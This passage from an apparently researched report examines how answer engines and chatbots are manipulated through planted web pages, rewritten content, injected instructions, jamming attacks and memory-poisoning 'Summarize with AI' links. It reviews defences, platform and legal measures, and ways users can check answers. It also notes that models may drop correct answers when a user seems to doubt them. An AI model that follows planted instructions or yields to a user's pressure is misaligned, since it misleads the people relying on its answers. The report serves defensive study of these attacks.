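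This definition of success could be unfair to honest publishers. The rewritten pages kept their facts, so an answer that cites one may be sound. Without the defence, the reranker included the rewritten page among its five choices in 56% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected from picking at random. The 6.20% rate with the defence therefore almost certainly means that the system pushes the page well below where its original would have ranked, rather than only cancelling the advantage of rewriting. A publisher who hired someone to make a page clearer for answer engines could disappear from the answers. The test also included no pages that an AI had merely tidied, so it can't show whether the reranker demotes optimised pages specifically or AI-polished prose in general.

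GEO Defender held up reasonably well against the four of the seven rewriting methods that were new to it, but none of the seven adjusted its pages in response to the defence. A real seller could keep rewriting a page until the engine cited it again. In the tests on injected instructions, a better-trained attacker succeeded far more often, which is a reason to expect the 6.20% to rise. Each case also had only one rewritten page among nine ordinary ones. If optimisation becomes routine, the reranker may have to choose among ten rewritten pages, which it was not trained to do.

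Adding more layers of defence doesn't necessarily prevent manipulation. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines several defences, which reduced the success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1%. They were less effective against attacks adapted to get around them, because layers that rely on the same retrieved pages can fail together.

### Giving more weight to reputable sources

An engine can weigh sources by reputation, which is information from outside the text. It might count a hospital's page more heavily than an unknown blog, so an attacker would have to plant several blogs to outweigh it.

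*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) does something similar, using a page's search rank as a sign of reliability. The model answers from each page separately, and another program checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system then looks for the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and uses search rank to choose between sets. It would leave out a planted page at rank nine that contradicts four higher-ranked pages. If planted pages form the largest consistent set, the system may leave out the honest pages even if they rank higher.

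Search rank is convenient to use but a poor guide to honesty, because it partly reflects relevance and popularity, and manipulators have spent decades learning to raise it. Xiang and colleagues left rank and publication date out of RobustRAG because an attacker can manipulate both.

A reputation score for a whole site has a different weakness, which is that a manipulator can publish on a site with a good score. The Fudan group planted its articles on sites that engines already cited often, and a press release about a "bestselling" book reached Google through the Associated Press. In both cases the text would have benefited from the site's reputation. An engine could score individual authors or accounts instead, but it would need a history for each one, and a manipulator can buy an old account.

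Weighting sources by reputation also favours established sites. AI Overviews often cite sites from outside Google's ordinary top ten, and weighting by rank would reduce their influence. Some of those sites are probably unreliable, but others will be specialists, local newspapers or small manufacturers that know their subject better than a famous magazine does. A new site can't build a reputation if the engine never shows it, so an engine that adopts this defence would have to reserve some places for unfamiliar sources and accept the risk.

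### Requiring independent confirmation

Martinez recommends comparing independent sources. An engine could make this a rule by stating a claim as fact only if at least two independent sources support it. The claims in Germain's article about hot dogs would fail this test because only that one article supports them.

Asking a model to be careful does little. Li and colleagues tested an instruction to prefer claims that other results corroborate and not to rely on a suspicious page alone. On average, it lowered citations of the rewritten page only from 50.32% to 46.98%. The drop was larger for GPT-5.5, from 45.45% to 36.36%, but its citations to honest pages also fell, from 89.66% to 71.67% of the clean level. This was a hard test because the rewritten pages were factually faithful, so other pages may well have supported their claims. The instruction might work better against an invented claim,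 which Li and colleagues didn't test.

An engine can establish that sites agree much more easily than it can establish that they are independent. If it just counted sites, it would find plenty of confirmation for the press release about the book, which hundreds of sites reprinted, and for many of the stories that the Pravda network copies.

Similarity could be useful here if the engine counted similar pages as one vote instead of deleting them. Zheng and colleagues suggest merging near-identical planted pages, which is partly why they tested only one per question. If an engine recognised the forty supplement articles as one source, they would count as one vote. A mistake would also do less harm than under TrustRAG, because ten hospitals with the same advice would still count as one vote. But a manufacturer can have the articles written in forty different styles, and the engine would then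 need evidence about the accounts that published them, such as Tang and colleagues collected.

Requiring a second source excludes true claims that are too new to have been confirmed. These can include a scandal uncovered by a local newspaper, a laboratory's surprising result, or a small company's description of its own product. Searching for a second source also takes time. An engine can relax the rule by reporting a claim that has only one source and naming that source, for example by saying that only the manufacturer claims a product has certain benefits. The user then still gets the information and can see how much support it has.

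### Declining to answer

An engine can decline to answer when the evidence is too thin or too divided. This is the only one of these defences that clearly helps in a data void, because it works even when no honest pages exist, as long as the engine can detect that they are missing.

Suppose the engine in the ten-page vote answers only if one side leads by at least four votes. The planted article about the Cactus Gravity Protocol leads 1 to 0, so the engine declines to answer. In the question about blood thinners, where A leads 7 to 1, the attacker must now alter five pages instead of four to make B win.

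But the attacker now needs fewer pages to prevent an answer. Two altered pages reduce A's lead to 5 to 3, which is too small, whereas under a simple majority it took three to force a tie. A stricter rule makes false answers harder to plant and correct ones easier to suppress:

| Altered pages | Votes for A and B | Simple majority | Lead of four required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 and 1 | A | A |
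| 1 | 6 and 2 | A | A |
| 2 | 5 and 3 | A | No answer |
| 3 | 4 and 4 | No answer | No answer |
| 4 | 3 and 5 | B | No answer |
| 5 | 2 and 6 | B | B |

Some manipulators only need to keep the engine from giving a clear answer. A supplement maker with six failed trials, for example, would benefit from an answer that the evidence is unclear. Security researchers have built "jamming" attacks, which plant a page to stop a system from answering, and Zhou and colleagues included one in their tests.

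Declining also takes answers away from people who aren't under attack. Zhou and colleagues note that a model could defeat every attack by refusing every question, but it would then be useless. NewsGuard's audits give a rough idea of this tradeoff in real products. When chatbots stopped declining NewsGuard's questions, they gave more false answers and more correct debunks. An engine that went back to declining such questions would probably give fewer of both.

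The best threshold depends on the subject. A wrong answer about blood thinners can injure someone, so a high threshold makes sense there, especially if the engine refers the user to a pharmacist. A user asking for the best brunch in Detroit may prefer a weakly supported suggestion to none.

### From test systems to working engines

None of these experiments took place inside ChatGPT search, AI Overviews or Perplexity. RobustRAG used real Google results but small models, and GRADA and TrustRAG used standard question sets with fixed collections of text. GEO Defender used recent models and real web pages, but the ten candidates were chosen in advance. Yu and colleagues write that SCI-Defense is in use at TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's affiliations, but they report no results from its use there.

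Most of the tests also had a correct answer to check against, such as the name of a company's chief executive. But users ask answer engines for recommendations and summaries of disputed evidence, where honest sources differ and a manipulator only has to shift the overall impression. The tests of SCI-Defense come closest to this kind of question, with shopping recommendations. For the eight supplement trials, nobody has measured whether any of these defences would restore the six missing ones.

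The behaviour of working engines reveals little about their defences. AI Overviews eventually stopped naming Germain as a hot dog champion. A rule requiring confirmation could explain that, but so could a manual correction after the publicity. Bing often showed no summary in the NPR test, which could have been a precaution, but most of the summaries it did show failed to debunk the false story.

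## What can companies, publishing platforms and the law do outside the model?

Filters and ranking changes act on a page after the engine has fetched it. Companies, platforms and governments can also discourage manipulation by penalising the site that published the page, closing the account that posted it, or fining the business that paid for it. These measures work best against somebody with something to lose, such as a supplement maker with a website and a brand name to protect. The vendor who sold the Fudan researchers 13 posts for $14 risks only replaceable accounts, and a foreign state can usually ignore another country's courts.

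### What Google's spam policy forbids

Google changed the definition of spam in the opening paragraph of its search spam policies in mid-May 2026. The old definition covered web content designed to deceive users or manipulate Search in order to rank highly. It fitted answer engines badly, because AI Overviews often cite pages that don't rank highly. The new definition covers techniques used to get content featured prominently, including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google described the change as a clarification, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026), so its position is that the policies apply to all of Search, including generated answers.

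Several of Google's specific rules already covered methods described in the earlier sections. Google bans white text on a white background and cloaking, which means showing a search engine different content from what visitors see. Its rule on "scaled content abuse" covers large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, including pages spread over several sites to hide how many there are. The forty supplement articles would probably break that rule if they added little of value. In a guide for website owners, Google adds that the rule also covers writing a separate page for every way a person might phrase a question, or for every query its own AI might generate from that question, if the main purpose is to manipulate answers.

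Google uses automated systems and, when needed, human reviewers to find sites that violate its policies. It may then rank those sites lower or leave them out of its results. If a site keeps trying to evade the policies, Google may remove more of the site's pages or exclude it from some search features.

Google's rules on paid promotion have a gap because they mainly cover links. Its older ranking methods treat a link as a recommendation, so the policy forbids buying links unless the publisher adds a tag that stops them from passing ranking credit. A language model reads the words around the link regardless of the tag. A supplement maker could pay for an article, have its links tagged correctly and still get the product's name into an answer.

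Some firms already sell mentions of this kind. The agency First Page Sage places a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients (PPC Land, 2026, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation). Its chief executive said that repeating "highest-rated for sciatica" on company blogs can be enough to make a hot tub ChatGPT's first recommendation for sciatica. This may well break Google's general rule against manipulating answers, but Google would have to discover it to enforce the rule. Its guide for website owners only advises against "inauthentic mentions", on the grounds that they help less than people think.

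Google's site reputation policy has a similar limit. It covers third-party content that a site publishes mainly so the content can benefit from the site's ranking, such as a casino page on a medical site. But Google lists wire services, press release services and forums as examples that don't break the policy, so the $80 press release about a "bestselling" book would probably be allowed, at least on the wire services. For users in the European Economic Area, Google no longer demotes pages under this policy, but it may rank the section with the third-party content separately from the rest of the site.

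### What enforcement has achieved

Google enforces many of its rules through spam updates, which are changes to its automated systems. Its status dashboard lists four in 2026 (March, June, August and September), one in 2025 and three in 2024. The June update was the first after the policy change. It took two days to roll out, and Google called it "a normal spam update", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out* (2026). It did not cover link spam or the site reputation policy. Google wouldn't tell the publication what share of searches the update affected, and didn't tie it to generated answers in the announcement.

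The best descriptions of penalised sites come from search consultants. GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) examines four anonymous sites that lost much of their traffic in August. One lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries, and another had 1.5 million pages in Google's index. All four relied on thin or mass-produced pages, and none involved a planted false claim. GSQi reports that a penalised site can also drop out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and out of ChatGPT when ChatGPT draws on Google's results. PPC Land cites court filings that show OpenAI buying scraped copies of those results. If ChatGPT does use them, Google's penalties also give its users some protection.

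These updates are suited to catching large, careless operations. Germain's hot dog article was a single page on a real journalist's website, so there was no mass production to detect.

Lists in which a company ranks itself first offer a more direct test. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 business software searches on April 15, May 15 and June 8, 2026. Eighty searches produced an overview. Those overviews cited companies' self-promoting lists 323 times, and in 224 cases (69%) they did not recommend the list's publisher. For example, when asked for the best system for selling courses, Google repeatedly cited a list by Oasis LMS but recommended four competitors named in it. Ray concludes that Google now separates the pages it cites from the brands it recommends.

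That may be right, but the figures don't show that Google's policy caused it. Ray's three dates fall on both sides of the policy change, but the published rate combines them, so it can't be used to compare before and after. There is also no figure for how often the same companies would have been recommended without their lists. The lists accompanied a recommendation 31% of the time. If an obscure company would otherwise appear in 5% of answers, 31% would be a large increase. But Ray found that the recommended companies were mostly well-known ones that many other sites already praised, so their lists may have contributed little.

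Other data suggest a different conclusion. Ray also describes more than 40 sites, many with hundreds of self-promoting lists, that began to lose search traffic around January 20. But Growth Memo, a search-marketing newsletter, reports separate research that found no apparent drop in how often six AI products cite such lists. Its own comparison of 2,400 queries over 2026 found fewer lists of all kinds at the top of Google's results, while lists published by vendors gained traffic, according to PPC Land. Google may have demoted the worst offenders and left the tactic working for everyone else.

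A penalty on a whole site can deter a supplement maker that depends on search traffic, because losing that traffic may cost more than the lists ever earned. It has little effect on a vendor that posts on other people's sites. The Pravda network would lose something if Google removed its sites, but it already has more than 150 of them and can register more.

Penalties also need safeguards against sabotage. If an engine punished whichever brand a planted post praised, a seller could get a competitor removed by buying posts that praise it. Google's rules mostly avoid this by penalising the site that carries the content, but they therefore miss a brand that advertises only through other people's accounts.

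### What the other engine companies have done

Microsoft had a rule against prompt injection almost two years before Google's clarification. *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2024) reports that by July 2024, under Microsoft's guidelines for website owners, its search engine, Bing, could demote or delist a site for text intended to carry out prompt injection. In February 2026 Microsoft rewrote the guidelines to cover Copilot's answers as well as search results. Search Engine Journal reports that they now have a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, and that the rule on keyword stuffing also covers language engineered to trigger citations. In the guidelines, Microsoft also accepts generative engine optimization as legitimate and advises publishers to state facts directly and put essential information near the top.

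For "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft has published searches that a company's security team can run on its own email and Teams messages to find links to AI assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". One search identifies the employees who clicked, so the employer knows whose saved memories need checking. People who use an assistant at home have no security team to run these searches.

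OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it takes steps to "detect, disrupt and expose" low-credibility sources and suspected covert influence, according to PPC Land. Google said its search features rely on ranking systems it has hardened against spam for years, and that Gemini uses filtering and other checks to prevent large-scale manipulation. A Google spokesperson told Phan Nay that the company has "robust protections" against common forms of manipulation, and called the work a cat-and-mouse game. None of these statements includes a figure, such as the number of sources removed or the share of planted pages that still get through, so outsiders can't judge how well the measures work.

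Anthropic's published tests, covered earlier, measure whether its models obey injected instructions, not whether they are misled by false articles. However, Ray found that when users ask Claude for the best search consultants, it often warns them that marketers have spammed the whole category. Perplexity was among the companies that acknowledged the Fudan group's report, but that doesn't show that it changed which sites it cites.

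### When the engine and the platform are different companies

An engine's owner can stop citing a planted Reddit comment, but only Reddit and its moderators can delete the comment or close the account. They can also see things that the engine's owner can't, such as the account's other posts, how new it is, and what other members say about it. The owner, however, can see which threads the engine's answers rely on. The Fudan researchers identified this gap, in which neither side has all the information.

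Platforms and answer engines also have different incentives. Volunteers moderate Reddit's communities, mostly to keep discussions useful to members. A friendly comment about a new peptide may do little harm in a thread of 300 comments, where members can challenge it. The same comment matters much more if an engine presents it to thousands of people who never see the replies. The biohacking moderators who complained about covert promotion are in effect doing unpaid quality control for the engines.

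Strict entry rules, like Reddit's, help against cheap campaigns, but they also keep out honest newcomers, and a vendor can get around them by using old accounts. Google acknowledges in its spam policies that site owners often don't know about spam that users have added, yet a site can still lose its ranking because of it. That puts some pressure on platforms to moderate, although it would be hard for an engine to drop a site as useful as Reddit over a few bad threads.

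Wikipedia's terms of use require paid editors to disclose their employer and client, and its editors expect claims to have reliable published sources. A supplement maker's employee could still edit anonymously, but other editors can inspect every past change to the page and reverse it. An answer engine that reads only the current text cannot detect that a sentence was added ten minutes ago or that editors are disputing it.

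Platforms and the companies that run answer engines could share more information. Google and OpenAI both signed agreements in 2024 to license Reddit's posts, and contracts like these could require the platform to report deleted posts immediately and the AI company to stop using them. Answers would then no longer cite posts for days after their deletion. The AI company could also tell moderators when its engine's answers start to rely heavily on an old thread, so they can check it for new comments. Such agreements would help on a few large platforms but do nothing about press releases or private blogs.

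### Laws against fake reviews and hidden advertising

A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-written ones, and testimonials from people who don't exist or never used the product. It also bans companies from presenting review sites they control as independent. Courts can impose a civil penalty for each violation if the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. The Commission's separate endorsement guides advise advertisers to disclose when they have paid someone to recommend a product.

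A supplement maker that paid for a Reddit comment by an invented satisfied customer would probably break these rules. A list on the maker's own website that ranks its product first is harder to challenge under them, because readers can see who published it. A false health claim in that list could still count as deceptive advertising. The rules concern messages that mislead consumers, so it is less clear whether they apply to hidden text that only a model reads.

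A regulator can demand invoices and emails, which would reveal a payment that no detector can find in an article's text. It can't do this for every suspicious article, so enforcement is most useful against vendors with many clients in the same country and against brands that run large campaigns.

The threat of legal action may already deter some manipulation. Edward Sturm, a search consultant, told Phan Nay that the risks of defamation suits and of being blacklisted by search engines have kept companies from using these methods to spread lies. That is one practitioner's impression, and the false safety claim about cannabis gummies suggests that these risks don't deter everyone. Sturm also pointed out that people can inject prompts anonymously, so there may be nobody to sue.

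Chinese advertising law requires that consumers be able to recognise advertisements. Tang and colleagues interpret the rules as making much of the network they found unlawful. The state television programme about the invented wristband was not a legal penalty, and the accounts were still publishing promotional articles in September. A rule that holds the client responsible as well as the account would be more likely to work, because the client has a business to protect.

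Advertising law is of little use against a foreign government. The European Union has instead used sanctions, which have banned distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in the EU since 2022. An engine can apply such a ban to named websites, but the same material can still reach it through other sites. Copilot, for example, has cited the Pravda network's posts on VK.

### The European duty to look for manipulation

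The EU's Digital Services Act regulates answer engines rather than the people who manipulate them. It places extra duties on search engines and platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit as a very large online platform, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU. Google Search already has these duties, but ChatGPT and Reddit have until January 2027 to comply.

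A designated company must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public security or people's health. Article 34 of the Act, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires the assessment to consider how "intentional manipulation of their service, including by inauthentic use" affects these risks. The company must keep the assessment's supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. An outside auditor must examine the company every year, and fines can reach 6% of its global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026).

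From January, the same law will therefore require both OpenAI and Reddit to examine manipulation of their services. If companies pay for Reddit comments to change ChatGPT's answers about hormone therapy, neither OpenAI nor Reddit can easily say the other is responsible. However, the Act doesn't require the two to share data with each other, and a regulator would still have to decide that the risk was systemic. Propaganda before an election clearly falls within the law's aims, a planted recommendation for a Detroit brunch restaurant does not, and dishonest promotion of a joint supplement might.

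The designation also leaves unclear whether OpenAI must assess the risks of answers that ChatGPT gives without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid service and based the designation on its search function. They argue that the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If regulators agree, the assessment could include propaganda that a model absorbed in training, which OpenAI could otherwise treat as outside its search duties.

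The Act requires a company to take reasonable measures against risks, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is honest. It can still apply when anonymous vendors or foreign states manipulate answers, because the regulator doesn't need to identify them. The regulator only has to show that the engine's owner failed to assess the risk or to respond adequately.

### Audits, source records and incident reports

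Researchers mostly have to study answer engines by asking them questions, which is a weak way to find rare manipulation. In the first section's example, an engine cites a seller's page in 1.5% of its answers. An auditor who asks the question 100 times has about a 22% chance of never seeing the citation (0.985¹⁰⁰), even though the page may reach thousands of people if the question is popular. Asking far more often requires software, and Google's spam policies forbid automated queries without its permission. The rule is aimed at marketers who check their rankings, but it also applies to people investigating those marketers.

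Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request internal data for studies of systemic risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on a service. AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated systems, is already using the right to request internal data to study whether AI Overviews harm news publishers by taking their readers. Researchers will be able to make similar requests about ChatGPT once the Act's duties apply to it.

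The most useful data for studying manipulation would be a record of each step: the queries the engine generated, the pages it retrieved, the ones it passed to the model, the ones it cited, and the date of each stored copy. A researcher could then calculate separately how often a planted page is retrieved and how often the model then uses it. The company could also answer the same questions again with the suspect pages removed, to measure how much the campaign had changed the answers. None of the studies of commercial engines could measure this directly.

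Publishing these records for everyone would also help manipulators. A seller can already see which pages an engine cites. A full record would also show whether an uncited page was never retrieved or was dropped during reranking, so the seller would know what to fix. It makes more sense to give the complete record to auditors and approved researchers, and to show users a simpler version with details such as who publishes each source and whether the engine found the claim elsewhere.

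AI companies could use incident reports to warn each other about manipulation campaigns. The OECD already runs a public monitor of AI incidents, but its entry on recommendation poisoning relies on an AI-generated summary of press coverage. Reports from the companies that run the engines could include the planted text, the sites and accounts that carried it, and the dates. Other companies could then search their own indexes for the same material, which would help because a vendor often posts one article on several sites to reach several engines. Security specialists have a similar system for software attacks, and one of their shared catalogues, MITRE ATLAS, now lists memory poisoning as a technique.

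A reporting system would need to check the reports people submit. A supplement seller who can't beat a competitor's honest page might report it as planted. If the engines acted on reports automatically, a false report would be an easier way to change the answer than writing forty articles.

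## Can users check a chatbot's answer for themselves?

Users can try to check a chatbot's answer by opening the cited pages, asking the question again, asking the chatbot whether it is sure, or finding out what other people say about the source. They can't demand a vendor's invoices or read an engine's search logs.

### Opening the citations

The most obvious check is to open the links and see whether the pages support the answer. With early answer engines, they often didn't. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), people judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that made checkable claims, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them. The share of supporting citations ranged from 63.6% to 89.5% between engines.

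Google's AI Overviews did better in an audit from the spring of 2026. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used a language model to break 7,491 overviews into 98,020 short claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited. About 11% of the claims lacked adequate support. The cited pages didn't address 7.0%, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The two audits aren't directly comparable, because a short claim is easier to support than a whole sentence, and Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited.

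Xu and colleagues also left out posts on Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, although YouTube was the site the overviews cited most. A claim from a forum post may therefore have counted as unsupported, and the audit can't show how faithfully overviews report such posts.

Support was much weaker for health questions. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 of them to Google in September. They estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, though none of the cited pages gave that advice. Overviews were also more likely to have no citations when a poor answer could do more harm. In the highest-risk group, 17.6% had none, compared with 6.4% in the lowest. Differences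 in the questions may explain much of the gap between the two audits. The health questions averaged 44 words, while more than a third of the overviews that Xu and colleagues examined were about sports.

Users who open an answer's links can discover that it has little support. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI Overview named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before the fight. The overview cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said Paul had won. A reader would have had to open that link to notice the problem.

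Checking that a cited page supports the chatbot's claim does little against planted pages, because a manipulator writes the page to support the claim. A planted claim may even pass more easily than an honest one, since an honest summary of mixed evidence has to combine several pages and won't match any one of them word for word. Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well citations supported an overview and how accurate it was when graded against criteria written by physicians. Links show users where a claim came from, but users still have to judge whether to trust the source.

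### Asking again, or asking another engine

Grossman and colleagues measured how much the sources change when someone repeats a question or asks it on a different service. In December 2025, they compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. In the table, 1 means identical sets of pages and 0 means no pages in common. The repeated runs used 100 queries, and the comparisons between services used 7,439.

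| Comparison | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results, run twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, run twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, run twice | 0.46 |
| AI Overviews and ordinary results | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |

A second engine is therefore more likely than a second run of the same engine to bring in new pages, even when one company owns both engines. Engines from different companies also differ in the sites they cite. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 sites cited most often by a GPT model with search to the top 100 for AI Overviews and found an overlap of only 24%.

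The products that an engine names can also change when a question is repeated. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, repeated questions about electronics, sports goods and telephone services within a day. On average, only 33% to 48% of the brands named in a pair of answers appeared in both. Someone who asks about joint supplements three times and gets three different favourites has little reason to trust any of them.

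Even yes-or-no answers can change when a user asks again. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked five engines the same questions five minutes apart. With randomness set as low as each engine allowed, the yes-or-no answer changed for 9% to 27% of the questions, depending on the engine. When they asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, AI Overviews answered no, then yes five minutes later and again the next day. The first answer was right, so a user who asked all three times and went with the majority would have been wrong.

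Disagreement between repeated answers is still a useful warning. It suggests that the evidence is thin or divided, or that the engine found different pages each time. In the same study, all ten of Google's ordinary results supported the same answer for only 16% of the questions. Asking again reveals some of the disagreement that a single answer leaves out, but the user can't tell from a changed answer which version is right.

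Asking a chatbot the same question again protects users less when a planted claim appears in most of its answers. Suppose the claim appears in 30% of answers, and each answer is independent of the others. Someone who asks three times has a 63% chance of seeing answers both with and without the claim, and only a 3% chance of getting the claim every time. If the claim appears in 90% of answers, the chance of getting it all three times rises to 73%.

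Agreement is harder to interpret, because engines can share a source, such as a widely reprinted press release. Even engines with low average overlap can cite the same articles in a data void. Eight of the ten engines that Liu and colleagues tested cited the Cactus Gravity Protocol articles within a week, so a user who picked three of the ten at random would have had a 47% chance of picking only engines that cited them.

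Agreement between engines means more if they cite different publishers who did their own work, such as two laboratories that each tested a supplement. Users should therefore compare the sources as well as the answers. They should also repeat the question while logged out, in case a "Summarize with AI" button has saved a company's name to the assistant's memory.

### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

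Many people check an answer by questioning the chatbot that gave it. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) asked students how they identify false answers, and 46% of the comments described some kind of verification. Some students checked lecture slides or other reliable sources, while others asked the same model to elaborate, give its source, or rate its confidence. The study didn't test whether these methods work.

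Asking "Are you sure?" probably doesn't help against planted text. If the engine doesn't search again, it relies on the same pages, including the planted one that supports the claim. Agnoli and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident. A model may also abandon a correct answer because the user seems to doubt it, so the user can't learn much from either a firm reply or a retraction.

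Asking for evidence is more promising. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Mike Caulfield recommends getting the engine's first answer, then asking for the evidence for and against the claim. Caulfield, who teaches people to evaluate online information, worked with Google on a curriculum for AI Mode and ran more than 1,000 tests of it. He reports that almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, and that questions about evidence were the most useful.

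In Caulfield's example, a social media post blamed the company Bowlero for the decline of bowling leagues. AI Mode's first answer largely restated the post. After the follow-up, AI Mode also gave the company's side, including a figure of about $60,000 in revenue from one busy Saturday of casual play. Many of the citations led to Reddit, and Caulfield advises anyone who plans to share such a figure to find out where it came from.

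This is the experience of one person, who graded the results with a program he built and gives no figures for the improvement. He also didn't test planted claims. Still, asking for evidence against a claim is one of the few checks aimed at what an answer leaves out. In the example of the eight supplement trials, it might lead the engine to look for the six that found no benefit. The check would fail if the manufacturer's forty articles filled the new search results too.

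### Reading laterally

Lateral reading means leaving a page to find out what others say about its author and its claims. *ReadProbe* (2023) traces the idea to the researchers Wineburg and McGrew, who watched students, historians and professional fact-checkers evaluate unfamiliar websites. The students and historians stayed on the page and read it closely. The fact-checkers soon opened new tabs to search for information about the site, and they judged its credibility faster and more accurately.

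Caulfield turned this into a routine called SIFT, which *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) summarises as four steps:

- Stop before believing or sharing the claim.
- Investigate the source.
- Find better coverage.
- Trace the claim to its original context.

People can learn to check answers for themselves. In a controlled study in Lincoln, Nebraska, students who learned lateral reading nearly doubled their ability to make wise choices compared with peers in regular classes, according to a researcher's account in Education Week (2023). In a Canadian study, seven hours of teaching led to a sixfold increase in the use of fact-checking techniques. But *Althea* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, cites evidence that learners still rely on weak signs of credibility after such lessons.

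The Nebraska and Canadian studies concerned online information in general and did not test AI answers. The case for using the method on AI answers rests mostly on argument and classroom experience. *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?* (Wineburg and Ziv, 2024) objects to the common advice to be wary of anything that "sounds fishy", because people usually ask about things they don't know. When one of the researchers asked a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, it answered that a British soldier fired first and that two or three British soldiers died. Nobody knows who fired first, and no British soldier died. Only someone who already knew the history would have noticed the errors.

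An AI answer also has no author to look up, so the user has to investigate the cited pages instead, which takes longer. In *SIFT for AI*, Caulfield describes a class that checked a claim that chocolate improves memory. The AI answer linked to a news site, which linked to the study. The study's highlights mentioned flavanols, compounds found in cocoa, but not chocolate. The class learned in two clicks that the popular claim went further than the researchers had.

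Lateral reading is the best of these checks against a planted page, because the manipulator controls the page but usually not what everyone else has published. A search for Germain's hot dog contest would have found no organiser, no results and no other winner. If no independent source mentions a supposedly well-known event, that is a strong sign that something is wrong. A lack of coverage is weaker evidence against a small new company, which may be honest but not yet written about.

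The method can also lead the user back to the same planted page, because a Google search may show an AI Overview that relies on it above the links. Grossman and colleagues note that adding "-AI" to the query or choosing the "Web" tab removes the overview. Ordinary results aren't necessarily safer, since search engines failed more often than chatbots in the NPR test. The user has to check who published each result as well as how many agree.

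### What people do in practice

Few people open the sources that AI answers cite. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025 in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. About 1% of visits to a page with an AI Overview led to a click on a source the overview cited. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when there was an overview and 15% when there wasn't. They were also more likely to end their browsing session after seeing a page with an overview (26% against 16%).

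The 1% is probably a little low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted at most three cited links per overview and collected the overviews in April, after the searches took place. The comparison also can't prove that overviews made people click less, but a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite found that overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

Low click rates on sources help manipulators, because a page that would look suspicious to a person can still influence thousands of people who never open it. Users who don't click aren't necessarily fooled, though, since many questions are too trivial to check and some users already know enough to judge the answer.

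Chatbot users seem to check somewhat more often. In the user study for *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT users hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any system in the study. Users remained highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

People who do check can still end up with the wrong answer. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people four health questions and let them use web search and a chatbot side by side. The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of the available trials. Participants answered before and after searching and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

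| Question | Correct answer | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | No | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | No | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | Yes | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | Yes | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |

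On every question, participants moved towards the answer that the treatment works. This improved their scores when the treatment does work and lowered them when it doesn't. They did worst on the question about traction, even though 73% of them used both the web search and the chatbot for it. The study was small, and its chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and gave no links, so current products may do better. But supplement sellers would benefit from the same shift towards "it works", and in this study it happened without anyone planting content.

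Leaving the checking to an AI may also make people less able to do it themselves. *Althea* cites a study in which people who discussed the news with a persuasive AI fact-checker became more accurate straight away, but were worse at spotting false stories on their own four weeks later.

### Checking one forum post

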